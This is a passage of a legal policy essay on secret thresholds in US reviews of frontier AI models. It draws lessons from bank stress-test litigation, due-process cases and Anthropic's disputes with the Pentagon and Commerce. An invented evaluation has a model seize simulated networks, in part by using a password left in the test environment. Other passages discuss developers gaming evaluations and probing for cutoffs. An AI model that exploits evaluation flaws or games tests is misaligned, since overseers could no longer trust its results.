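A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. Barr (2025) recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that the government first used the tests in 2009 as an emergency measure to restore confidence in the banks. Since 2020, the results have determined part of each large bank's capital requirement. Capital is roughly the money a bank's owners would lose before its depositors and other creditors lost anything.

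Each February the Federal Reserve published a scenario, which included figures for unemployment and house prices. Its staff entered each bank's data into 21 linked models and projected the bank's capital over nine quarters. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula for the result, called the stress capital buffer:

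buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

All of these are percentages of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The buffer cannot be below 2.5%. A bank that fails to maintain it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 12%. The models project a low point of 9%, and the bank plans dividends equal to 0.5% of those assets. Its buffer is 12 − 9 + 0.5 = 3.5%, or $17.5 billion. If staff revise a model and the projected low point falls to 8.4%, the buffer rises to 4.1%, or $20.5 billion. The bank needs another $3 billion although its business has not changed, and it may not be able to tell which assumption caused the increase.

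The banks knew far more about how they were assessed than AI developers do. The formula, the minimum and the scenario were public, and the Federal Reserve described the models in outline, listed their main variables and published a summary of each bank's results. It withheld the full equations and the numbers in them. Of the five layers, only part of the scoring (layer 4) was secret, but that part could change required capital by billions of dollars. In 2024 buffers ranged from 2.5% to 13.9%, and several banks' buffers changed by more than a percentage point in a year, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *Plaintiffs' Motion For Summary Judgment* (2025).

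### The banks' lawsuit over secret models

On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would propose publishing its models. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued the next day in Ohio with four other business groups. They welcomed the announcement, but explained in their complaint that the deadline for challenging some existing rules was in February and they could not count on reform before then.

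Two of the banks' arguments would also matter to an AI developer. First, they argued that because the models applied to every bank above a certain size, they were rules of general applicability, which section 552 requires agencies to publish. Second, they argued that fair notice requires an agency to give notice before it restricts what a company can do with its own property, even if it imposes no penalty, whereas the cases described earlier mainly concerned punishment. A court that accepted this second argument could also apply it to a developer if officials had held back its model.

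The groups also argued that the law required the Federal Reserve to invite public comment on the models. They relied on *McLouth Steel Products Corp. v. Thomas* (1988), which concerned a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency used to predict how much hazardous material a steel company's waste would contain. The agency called the model one of many tools, but the appeals court in Washington held that officials had treated it as binding and should have invited comments first. By that reasoning, an AI benchmark could count as a rule if officials always followed its score. However, the comment requirement does not apply to military functions, and the government might argue that this exception covers a test run by the NSA.

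The Federal Reserve had explained in 2019 that if banks could see the models, they might change their businesses in ways that improved their results "without actually changing the risks they face". The groups replied that supervisors could catch such behaviour. They also argued that a bank could exploit a model only where it was wrong, and that outside experts could help to correct those errors. The second reply is persuasive for errors that are easy to fix, but every model simplifies, and a bank may find a weakness before the experts do.

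### Publication and the objections to it

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the models' equations, coefficients and known limitations. It proposed to do the same every year and to invite comments on scenarios and on important changes to the models. It expected that banks could then plan better and that outsiders would improve the models.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the plan to publish the Fed's stress test models. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would exploit weak points in the published models. For example, the new mortgage model no longer allowed for regional differences in losses, so a bank might be able to lend more in the riskiest areas without raising its projected losses. Barr pointed out that the Fed acknowledged in the proposal that gaming would increase but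 did not estimate by how much. Officials also could not take the models back if publication proved to be a mistake.

Barr also objected that the comment process would gradually make the tests easier, because banks would complain about models that were too strict and say nothing about those that were too lenient. He said the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or about $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected a stricter model of bank revenue to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

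Both sides agreed that banks hold more capital than the rules require. The banks called this a waste, because it reduced lending and protected them only against unexplained changes in the test. Barr valued the extra capital because it would help a bank survive a real crisis. A secret AI threshold could likewise make developers more cautious than the rules require. But officials who want more caution can publish a lower threshold, so everyone can see how much they are asking for.

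The comment process also delayed the new requirements. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' stress test capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate them with models that took account of public comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) dissented because the frozen buffers no longer reflected the banks' latest risks.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the final rules passed by six votes to one on September 30, 2026. They are largely the same as the proposals. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, the Federal Reserve will start averaging each bank's last two results in 2028, and expects this and the other changes to make requirements about half as volatile. It will also test banks with large trading businesses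 against two market shocks each year and count the worse result, which should make it harder to arrange a portfolio around a single shock.

*Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that the business groups told the court on December 3 that they were dropping their case, so the judge will not decide whether the secret models violated the publication rule or the Constitution. It is too early to know whether Barr was right about gaming, because the Federal Reserve has not yet set any buffers under the new rules.

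### Differences from AI reviews

The table compares the four regimes with the American AI framework. The row for banks describes the system before October 2025.

| Regime | What the public can see | Who sees the rest | How a firm learns whether it complies | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Types of attacker | Operators' vetted staff | Approved security plan, inspections, mock attacks | Court upheld the secrecy; GAO questioned industry influence |
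| Airport scanners | General duty to detect explosives; in Europe, approved machines | Manufacturers' vetted staff | Laboratory tests, with a chance to try again | GAO found scanners working to old standards |
| Chemical plants | Chemicals and reporting quantities | Officials and outside reviewers | Notice of the plant's tier | GAO and experts found major gaps in the formula |
| Large banks | Formula, scenarios, outline of the models, summary results | Federal Reserve staff | Annual result | Lawsuit, dropped after publication |
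| AI under Order 14409 | The phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | Designation, or an answer to a question | Records lawsuit, still pending |

In all four older regimes, a firm can tell from public facts that it has to take part. A bank knows when its assets reach $100 billion, and a chemical plant could weigh the chemicals it stored. An AI developer cannot tell, because the secret threshold determines which models are covered. The chemical tiers had a similar problem at the second stage, where officials decided which plants were high-risk, and the programme went wrong at that stage.

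The right precedent depends on why officials keep the AI threshold secret. If they are hiding it from foreign hackers, nuclear regulation is the better model, and vetted developers should see the number. The stress test is the closest precedent if officials worry that developers might tune their models to the threshold, but the Federal Reserve has now abandoned secrecy there. The government thus accepts some gaming by banks in return for predictability, and it would have to explain why it should treat AI developers differently. The Fed's decision does not prove that gaming is harmless, since a majority of its governors weighed the risks differently from Barr.

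A statute also authorised each of the four regimes. The appeals court relied on one of these statutes when it let the NRC withhold safeguards information, and the chemical programme stopped when Congress did not renew its authority. The government has identified no such statute for the AI framework, so there is no expiry date at which Congress must reconsider it.

The NRC can share its secrets because it deals with a few dozen sites whose operators already vet their staff. Homeland Security had about 3,500 high-risk plants, and a formula shared with all of them probably would not have stayed secret for long. Frontier AI developers are few enough for the nuclear approach, but classified information would be awkward for them to use. An employee with a clearance could not tell the threshold to colleagues without one, and those colleagues might be the people deciding what to train. Many of them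 are foreign citizens and would struggle to get a clearance. A start-up might have no cleared employees.

AI also changes much faster than reactors or scanners. The NRC revised its public description of attackers in 1994 and did not revise it again until 2007, which gave operators time to build what it required. The Federal Reserve took eleven months to turn its proposals into final rules, and the buffers did not change in the meantime. An AI threshold could be out of date before a process that long ended. This is a good reason to let officials change the threshold quickly, but they could still publish each new threshold on the day it took effect.

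The older regimes gave firms some way to contest a result, though not always a good one. A scanner company can submit an improved machine, and a chemical plant that had changed its operations could ask officials to reconsider its tier. Banks could ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider their buffers, but The Spokesman-Review reported that it first granted such a request in August 2024, when it lowered the requirement for Goldman Sachs. Volkova, in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained of "the absence of any meaningful appeals process". AI developers have even less recourse, since section 3 of the executive order provides no appeal.

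## Reasons, evidence and court review after a secret test

A developer that wants to contest a designation needs to know something about how officials reached it. Officials could disclose the rule, the result, the reasons or the evidence, and each is useful for a different purpose. The table uses the invented test from earlier sections, in which a model crosses the threshold if it takes full control of 12 of 40 simulated networks. One model takes control of 14.

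| What officials disclose | In the invented test | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Full control of 12 networks crosses the threshold | Plan its next model |
| The result | The model is covered | Accept the review, or object without knowing why officials chose the model |
| The reasons | The model took control of 14 networks | Compare the score with its own tests |
| The evidence | Logs of what the model did on each network | Look for mistakes |

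Suppose the agency accidentally left a password in a readable file on three of the networks, and the model simply used it. Without those three networks, the model would have scored 11, below the threshold. The developer could not discover the mistake from the result alone. A score of 14 might make the developer suspicious if its own tests had suggested 10, but somebody who understands the test would have to read the logs to find the mistake.

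### The right to see unclassified evidence

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, in and around airspace the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases for security risks, ordered construction to stop. President Barack Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Nobody told Ralls what evidence either order was based on.

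In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Obama had taken Ralls's property without due process. Officials should have warned Ralls of the decision, given it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A statute prevented courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that they could review the procedure. Ralls had no right to see classified evidence, and no court could decide whether the turbines endangered the Navy. A developer could therefore gain very little from *Ralls* if officials had classified everything about the evaluation of its model.

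The same court applied *Ralls* to a government blacklist in August 2026. The US Secretary of Defense had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on a list of "Chinese military companies", making it ineligible for certain government contracts. The Secretary let the company see the evidence only afterwards. Garcia (2026) wrote for the court in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that Hesai should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it before the decision became final. The government could postpone this only by showing a particular need, and a general appeal to national security was not enough.

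The Secretary argued that companies with advance notice might hide their links to foreign governments, for example by moving assets into new entities. Garcia replied that the Secretary had not explained how Hesai would do this, as a publicly traded company that already knew officials were interested in it. Officials who withheld reasons from an AI developer because the developer might tune its next model to the test would need a similarly specific explanation. They could probably justify withholding the test tasks, but would find it harder to justify withholding the model's score from its own developer.

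Hesai won a fair procedure but was not removed from the list. By the time of the judgment, the Secretary had published a new list that again included the company. The new list gave reasons because Congress had changed the law to require them.

A developer would first have to show that officials had deprived it of something the due process clause protects. Hesai had suffered damage to its reputation and lost the right to compete for contracts. A designation under Executive Order 14409, however, has no formal legal effect, and calling a model unusually capable does little damage to its developer's reputation. As long as the framework is legally voluntary, a developer probably has no constitutional right to reasons. It would have a much stronger claim if a designation stopped it from selling its model.

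### Two rulings on Anthropic's supply-chain label

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has produced two rulings on what the government must tell an AI developer. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon formally applied that label in early March under two statutes. The label concerns government purchasing, not capability thresholds.

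According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received formal notice of the result on March 4 but did not see the determination, which contained the reasons, until March 19. By then it had already sued in both California and Washington.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's entire rationale as a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum's main concern was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's executives explained that the company cannot reach a model once the military has deployed it, and that the department tests each new model first. The government offered no contrary evidence and shifted to other arguments.

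Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand, because it could easily have corrected this misunderstanding. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the label only through the lawsuit. Secrecy could not explain the lack of notice, since the government filed the whole record on the court's public docket.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. It was considering the other statute, which normally requires notice and a chance to respond before officials act but lets them delay both for an urgent national security interest. Hegseth had made a finding of urgency, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the department had satisfied due process by promptly telling the company about the exclusion and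 the reasons for it, then giving it a fair opportunity to object. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the label on June 3.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had read "supply chain risk" too broadly. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she wrote that Congress was concerned about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

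Both courts expected the government to give reasons and disagreed mainly about when it had to give them. The Washington ruling is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which the same court had decided five weeks earlier, unless Hegseth's finding of urgency counts as the particular need that *Hesai* requires. Lin saw no sign of urgency in her case and noted that the department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after announcing the label.

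On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until then, one label stays in force and Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation of Supply-Chain*.

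Even the statute that Anthropic lost under gives a company more protection than section 3 of the executive order. The statute requires officials to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and it gives the company 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision.

### Evidence that only the judge sees

When American officials rely on classified evidence, the judge usually reads it alone, without the other side's lawyers. This protects the secret, and the judge can notice if the evidence does not support the decision. But a judge who read the Pentagon's memorandum alone would have had no obvious reason to doubt that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely. A judge reading the logs of the invented test might also see a model enter a password and not realise that the agency had left the password in the test environment by mistake.

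The federal appeals court in California asked more of officials in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012). The Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets, partly because of classified evidence. The court held that officials should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence. It still upheld the freeze because it thought neither step would have changed the outcome. The judges in *Hesai*, by contrast, refused to assume that a hearing would have made no difference.

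In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the interests of the party excluded from a closed procedure. The advocate can argue that officials should disclose more, and can challenge the evidence that remains secret. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights had criticised the way it deported people on secret evidence.

The main weakness is that special advocates can't discuss the secret evidence with the person they represent. Once they have read it, they generally need permission to communicate with that person about the case at all. In practice, they can rarely call their own expert witnesses. In 2011 dozens of special advocates told the British government that the closed procedures they worked in were inherently unfair.

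In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), about foreign terrorism suspects held without trial, the European Court of Human Rights held that a special advocate could do little for a detainee who did not know enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. It found a breach for the detainees whose cases rested mainly on public allegations that were general, while the important evidence was in the closed material.

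An AI developer could prepare its special advocate better than most detainees can. Before the advocate read the secret file, the developer could list common faults in evaluations, such as stray passwords, broken scoring scripts and networks that reset halfway through an attack. But the developer might not think to explain that it has no remote access to a deployed model, because it would not expect anyone to think it did.

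A developer's own engineers would be more likely to spot such a mistake if some of them had clearances. According to Lin's order, Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so officials could probably have shown classified logs to some of its staff. A start-up could not wait that long and would need a special advocate with an independent technical expert.

### The gist of the case in European law

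In *ZZ v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the European Union's Court of Justice held that a state may keep evidence secret if disclosing it would endanger state security, but must always tell the person the essence of the grounds against them. Britain had refused to readmit a man with French and Algerian citizenship who had lived there for 15 years with his British wife and their children. A tribunal using special advocates upheld the refusal, mostly for reasons in a closed judgment. The Court of Justice also held that the state must prove that disclosure would harm its security.

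Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent more than a decade contesting a freeze on his assets in Europe. After the United Nations listed him in 2001 for alleged links to al-Qaeda, the EU froze his assets without telling him why. The Court of Justice struck that measure down in 2008, but the EU then gave him a short summary of reasons and kept the freeze. In *Commission v. Kadi* (2013), known as *Kadi II*, the Court accepted that most of the reasons were specific enough for him to answer. It still found the freeze unlawful, because he had answered them and the EU produced no evidence to support them. Such a measure needs at least one reason that is specific, has a solid factual basis and is enough by itself to justify it.

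A European agency that told a developer only that its model had "advanced cyber capabilities" would probably fail to meet the standard in *ZZ*, because the developer could do little but deny it. If the agency instead said "Your model took control of 14 networks, and the threshold is 12", the developer would have something specific to answer, and the agency would not have revealed any test tasks. Under *Kadi II*, the agency would then have to support that figure of 14 if the developer disputed it. It could show the logs to the court alone if disclosing them to the developer would endanger security.

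The European Court of Human Rights is less demanding about reasons. Václav Regner, a senior official at the Czech defence ministry, lost his security clearance because of an intelligence report he never saw. In *Regner v. Czech Republic* (2017), the court found no breach, by ten votes to seven. The Czech courts had read all the classified documents, could overturn the decision, and could look for faults that Regner had not raised. The majority still wished the Czech courts had explained, at least briefly, what they had checked and what the accusations were. Regner's later conviction for offences connected with defence contracts suggests officials had some grounds for concern.

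Three years later, the court explained when other safeguards can make up for missing information. Romanian authorities had expelled two Pakistani students as a threat to national security. The students received little more than the numbers of the legal provisions cited against them and had no lawyer who could read the file. The day after the expulsion ruling, the intelligence service published a press release with more detail than the students had received in court.

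In *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania* (2020), the court asked whether an independent authority had found the secrecy necessary and whether safeguards sufficiently compensated for it. These could include a summary of the facts, information about the procedure, a lawyer with access to the file, and an independent body with the power to examine the evidence and overturn the decision. The safeguards must be stronger when the person is told less. The court found that Romania had provided too few safeguards.

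On that approach, a state that gave a developer its score and the threshold could keep much of the evidence secret under the supervision of an ordinary court. A state that gave only the result would need something closer to a court with its own technical experts, full access to the test and the power to rerun it. The executive order meets neither standard, although as an American measure it does not have to. *Muhammad* concerned a right of foreigners facing expulsion and *Regner* concerned an employment dispute, so a European court would have to decide how far to extend their reasoning to a company's product.

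### The June 12 letter and its legal basis

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic stated the result, the legal provisions and a general danger, but gave no threshold or evidence. Accounts differ on whether the company had learned more beforehand. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also reports Anthropic's account, which is that a tester had found only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. If Sacks is right, the company knew about the concern and had an informal chance to respond, though perhaps not to any written evidence.

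A judge could not have chosen between these accounts without seeing the Amazon report and the results for comparable models. The report came from a private company and may not have been classified. If it was not, *Ralls* would support Anthropic's claim to see it. The government would have replied that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreign countries, and that attackers might have used the jailbreak while officials waited for an answer. The risk of an attack is a better argument for acting first than the Pentagon had in February, but it would not justify withholding the reasons for long.

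The letter's legal basis was also open to challenge, first because of the restriction's breadth. One of the provisions the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the department restricted access for foreign nationals from all countries, including Legion's Canadian developers.

It was also doubtful whether using the models remotely counted as an export. Users send questions to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the servers. Giving foreigners in the United States access to controlled technology is a deemed export only if it is a "release" of that technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026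 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government had two plausible replies. The first is that access to a model might be equivalent to release, because a foreign company could ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from that code to the original. The second is that instructions for a cyberattack might themselves be controlled technology. That would be a better reason to restrict particular answers than whole models, but the letter restricted the models themselves.

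Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible but called the document a "standardless export letter". The letter was still secret when he published that analysis on June 15, so he had to guess which provisions the department had used. Customers also could not identify the rule they might want to challenge.

Legion, the legal software company, sued a week after Bloomberg published the letter. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against it. Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped its claims within days of the letter's withdrawal, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). As a result, no court decided whether the letter was lawful or whether the department owed anyone reasons.

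Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American citizen off the No Fly List and argued that this ended his case. The Supreme Court disagreed because the government had not shown that it would keep him off the list if the same reasons arose again. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported a similar worry from Legion's chief executive, who asked who could say that officials would not do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. But a small company that has regained its supplier has little reason to pay for a test case.

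### Licences for speech

American courts demand much more from officials who license speech. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the law made it too hard to challenge a refusal. The Court held that a censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, specified time, and must prove there that the film is not protected speech. The court hearing the case must then decide promptly.

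If these rules applied to a compulsory AI review, officials could not hold a model back indefinitely while its developer tried to find out why. They would have to bring the case themselves and explain it to a judge. A secret threshold would also be difficult to reconcile with *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), a case about permits for newspaper boxes. The Supreme Court held that limits on an official's discretion must be explicit in the law's text, in a binding interpretation or in well-established practice. It would not presume that the mayor would act in good faith.

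The Court has relaxed the *Freedman* rules for permits that do not depend on what anyone says. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned permits for large events in public parks. The city did not have to go to court to defend a refusal, but it still needed adequate standards that a court could enforce. The government could argue that an AI review is similar because it measures what a model can do, not what opinions it expresses. Developers would answer that a model attacks a network by writing code, so the test depends on what it writes.

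No court has settled whether releasing a model is speech. The closest precedent also concerned export controls. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program online. A panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

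The panel had relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and it did not extend its ruling to all software. Nobody reads model weights that way, so the argument for protecting them as speech is weaker. A model's answers look more like speech because people do read them, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. Users may have a separate right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

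In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are protected speech. These protections also make practical sense, because a short deadline and a duty to explain the decision to a judge would help a developer either way, and officials would need to disclose the test tasks only to the court.

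### What a later ruling can repair

A court with access to the logs could correct the mistake about the password. If it could also see how the agency had treated other models, it could detect bias, such as officials designating only one of two models that had both scored 14. Publishing the threshold would do neither, because no one could tell from it whether officials had scored a particular model correctly. Developers would therefore need reasons and court review even if the rule were fully public.

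Court review can come too late to help a developer. Kadi waited almost 12 years for his final judgment, and the dispute over Anthropic's supply-chain label was still unresolved nine months after it began. The restrictions in the June letter lasted 18 days, less time than the government would normally have had to answer Legion's complaint. By the time a developer wins a case over a delayed launch, its model may no longer be worth selling. A judge could suspend a designation quickly, but judges are reluctant to do this in security cases. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's label, even though it thought the shortened procedure raised a novel and difficult question, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

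If a court keeps the scores in a closed judgment, other developers learn little more than which side won. Suppose instead that the scores are public, and that one court upholds the designation of a model that scored 14 while another overturns a designation because the correct score was 11. The next developer can then work out that the threshold is 12, 13 or 14. But that would take two lawsuits, and officials could make the knowledge useless by changing the test.

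A court can give future developers guidance by ordering the agency to publish the rule, or by refusing to enforce it until the agency does. In the British case about intelligence sharing, the hearing led the government to publish a summary it had not offered before. But a court can do this only if someone brings a case, and the developers who seek review after a designation are mostly those that officials have already stopped. A company that trained a weaker model because it feared crossing a secret threshold has no decision to challenge.

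## Proposals for partial disclosure and independent checks

A developer that trains a weaker model out of caution would benefit from knowing more of the rule or getting an official answer before training. Some reformers therefore want the government to publish most of its framework, while others want better private notice for developers. Other proposals would keep the criteria secret but let outsiders check how officials apply them. These checks can expose favouritism and mistakes, but they don't help a developer predict how the criteria will apply to its next model.

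### Publishing the framework and withholding the tests

The Cato Institute argues for withholding only what could help an attacker, mainly for the sake of public trust. A government evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and people have little reason to rely on an opinion if they don't know who gave it or why. Secrecy also gives people reason to suspect that a company passed because of its political connections.

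The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. According to CBS News, the group's Tim Harper argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Several senators also wrote to the administration asking for information, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

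If these requests succeeded, a start-up could at least find out how to submit a model. But the framework's text may not contain the threshold, which Protect Democracy treats in its lawsuit as a separate, classified matter. In that case, a developer whose model is near the threshold would still have to guess which side it falls on.

The text would not limit the government's other powers either. In October the Cato Institute drew attention to a remark by Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence. Michael had said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A developer could follow a published framework exactly and still not know what cooperation means.

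De Mooy asks for much more than the document. She thinks that developers, their customers and members of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the framework, and suggests what officials should provide for each:

- What makes a model covered? Officials should publish the categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the procedure by which the NSA Director decides.
- How long can a review last? There should be a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why.
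- Who gets early access? Officials should publish the criteria for choosing the approved organisations, of which there were about 100 in August.
- What can a developer do about a wrong decision? It should receive written reasons, a way to get the restriction lifted and an appeal to a different government authority.
- What does the public learn? There should be annual figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction.

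De Mooy also wants every review to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. This would have made the June events easier to follow. The launch of GPT-5.6 looked like a limited deployment, but officials never said so, and nobody outside knew what would end the limits.

The government would give up little by adopting her proposal on early access, because the criteria for choosing partners reveal nothing about the test. Keeping them secret also leaves a lot of room for abuse. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats.

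Her answer on coverage is less complete. She accepts that the benchmarks may stay classified and allows a classified assessment to trigger a review, but she also wants developers to be able to predict a review before a training run ends. They could do so only if officials added a public screen, such as a compute figure or a list of capabilities that developers can test for themselves. A simple screen would catch some harmless models. It would also have to be broader than the classified trigger, because otherwise a model that the screen cleared could still face a review.

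### What California and New York let developers redact

Two state laws already combine publication with secrecy, although they apply to developers' documents, not the government's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, developers must also publish a report summarising the results of their risk assessments, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

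A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and allows redactions. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 entitled the state's attorney general to see the framework with only the redactions that federal law required. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to follow California's law more closely.

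Federal officials could treat their own framework the same way. They could publish the seven pages, redact a number or the name of a target, and give a reason beside each redaction. This works only if someone can check the reasons. A developer in California decides for itself what to redact, and the state sees the full text only if it has cause to ask. If the White House redacted its own framework, someone outside the agencies that wrote it would have to check the reasons.

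### Private answers that developers can rely on

Clause 3(b) of the executive order lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, but contains no rules about the answer. For the answer to be useful, officials would need to give it by a deadline, explain their reasons and offer some protection to a developer that relies on it. Even then, the answer could not fully replace a foreseeable rule, because officials can test a model only after the developer has paid to train it.

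A deadline has little effect unless missing it has a consequence. De Mooy would let the developer go ahead if officials miss theirs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar blueprint, in which the Commerce Department's testing centre must evaluate each model but the developer may release it if the centre runs out of time. The review would then restrain developers only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. Blocking release until the review is finished would be worse for developers, because officials could stop any launch by doing nothing. One compromise would be to allow a single extension, for which a named official must give written reasons, and then let the developer release the model.

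The reasons could be brief. In the invented example with a threshold of 60, officials could tell a developer whether its model was covered, within ten points below the threshold, or further below it. Developers whose models scored 59 and 20 would then get different answers instead of the same "no". A dishonest developer could submit many slightly different versions to find the cutoffs, so officials would have to limit how often a company can ask about the same model.

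The security review of foreign investment is a precedent for protecting developers that rely on an answer. Once CFIUS, the committee in the *Ralls* case, has cleared a purchase, it normally can't reopen its review unless the parties gave it false or incomplete information or seriously broke a condition of the clearance. The buyer can therefore invest with some confidence even if it never sees the intelligence assessment.

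An AI model is harder to clear permanently, because people keep discovering new things it can do. One anonymous source said officials had approved Fable 5 before its launch. If so, a rule like the one for foreign investment would have required the Commerce Department to point to something new in June. The department would have cited the jailbreak, and Anthropic would have answered that older models on sale could do the same things. The developer's protection would depend on how a court read "new". The exception should at least require officials to put the new fact in writing.

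The protection would also have to bind the Commerce Department, not just the NSA, because Commerce could otherwise immediately undo a clearance with an export letter. Section 5(c) of the executive order denies developers any enforceable rights, so Congress would probably have to create this protection by statute.

Officials could publish the answers without names so that other companies could learn from them. The Internal Revenue Service does this with its private letter rulings, which tell a taxpayer how the agency will treat a planned transaction. Removing a name can hide one taxpayer among millions, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of a large coding model submitted in September might identify its developer. Officials could wait to publish until the model was on sale, when less information would need protection.

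### The FRONTIER Act

In July, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, the bill puts its main threshold in the statute, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Higher tiers of duties depend on a company's revenue and AI spending, so a developer can work out its tier from its own accounts.

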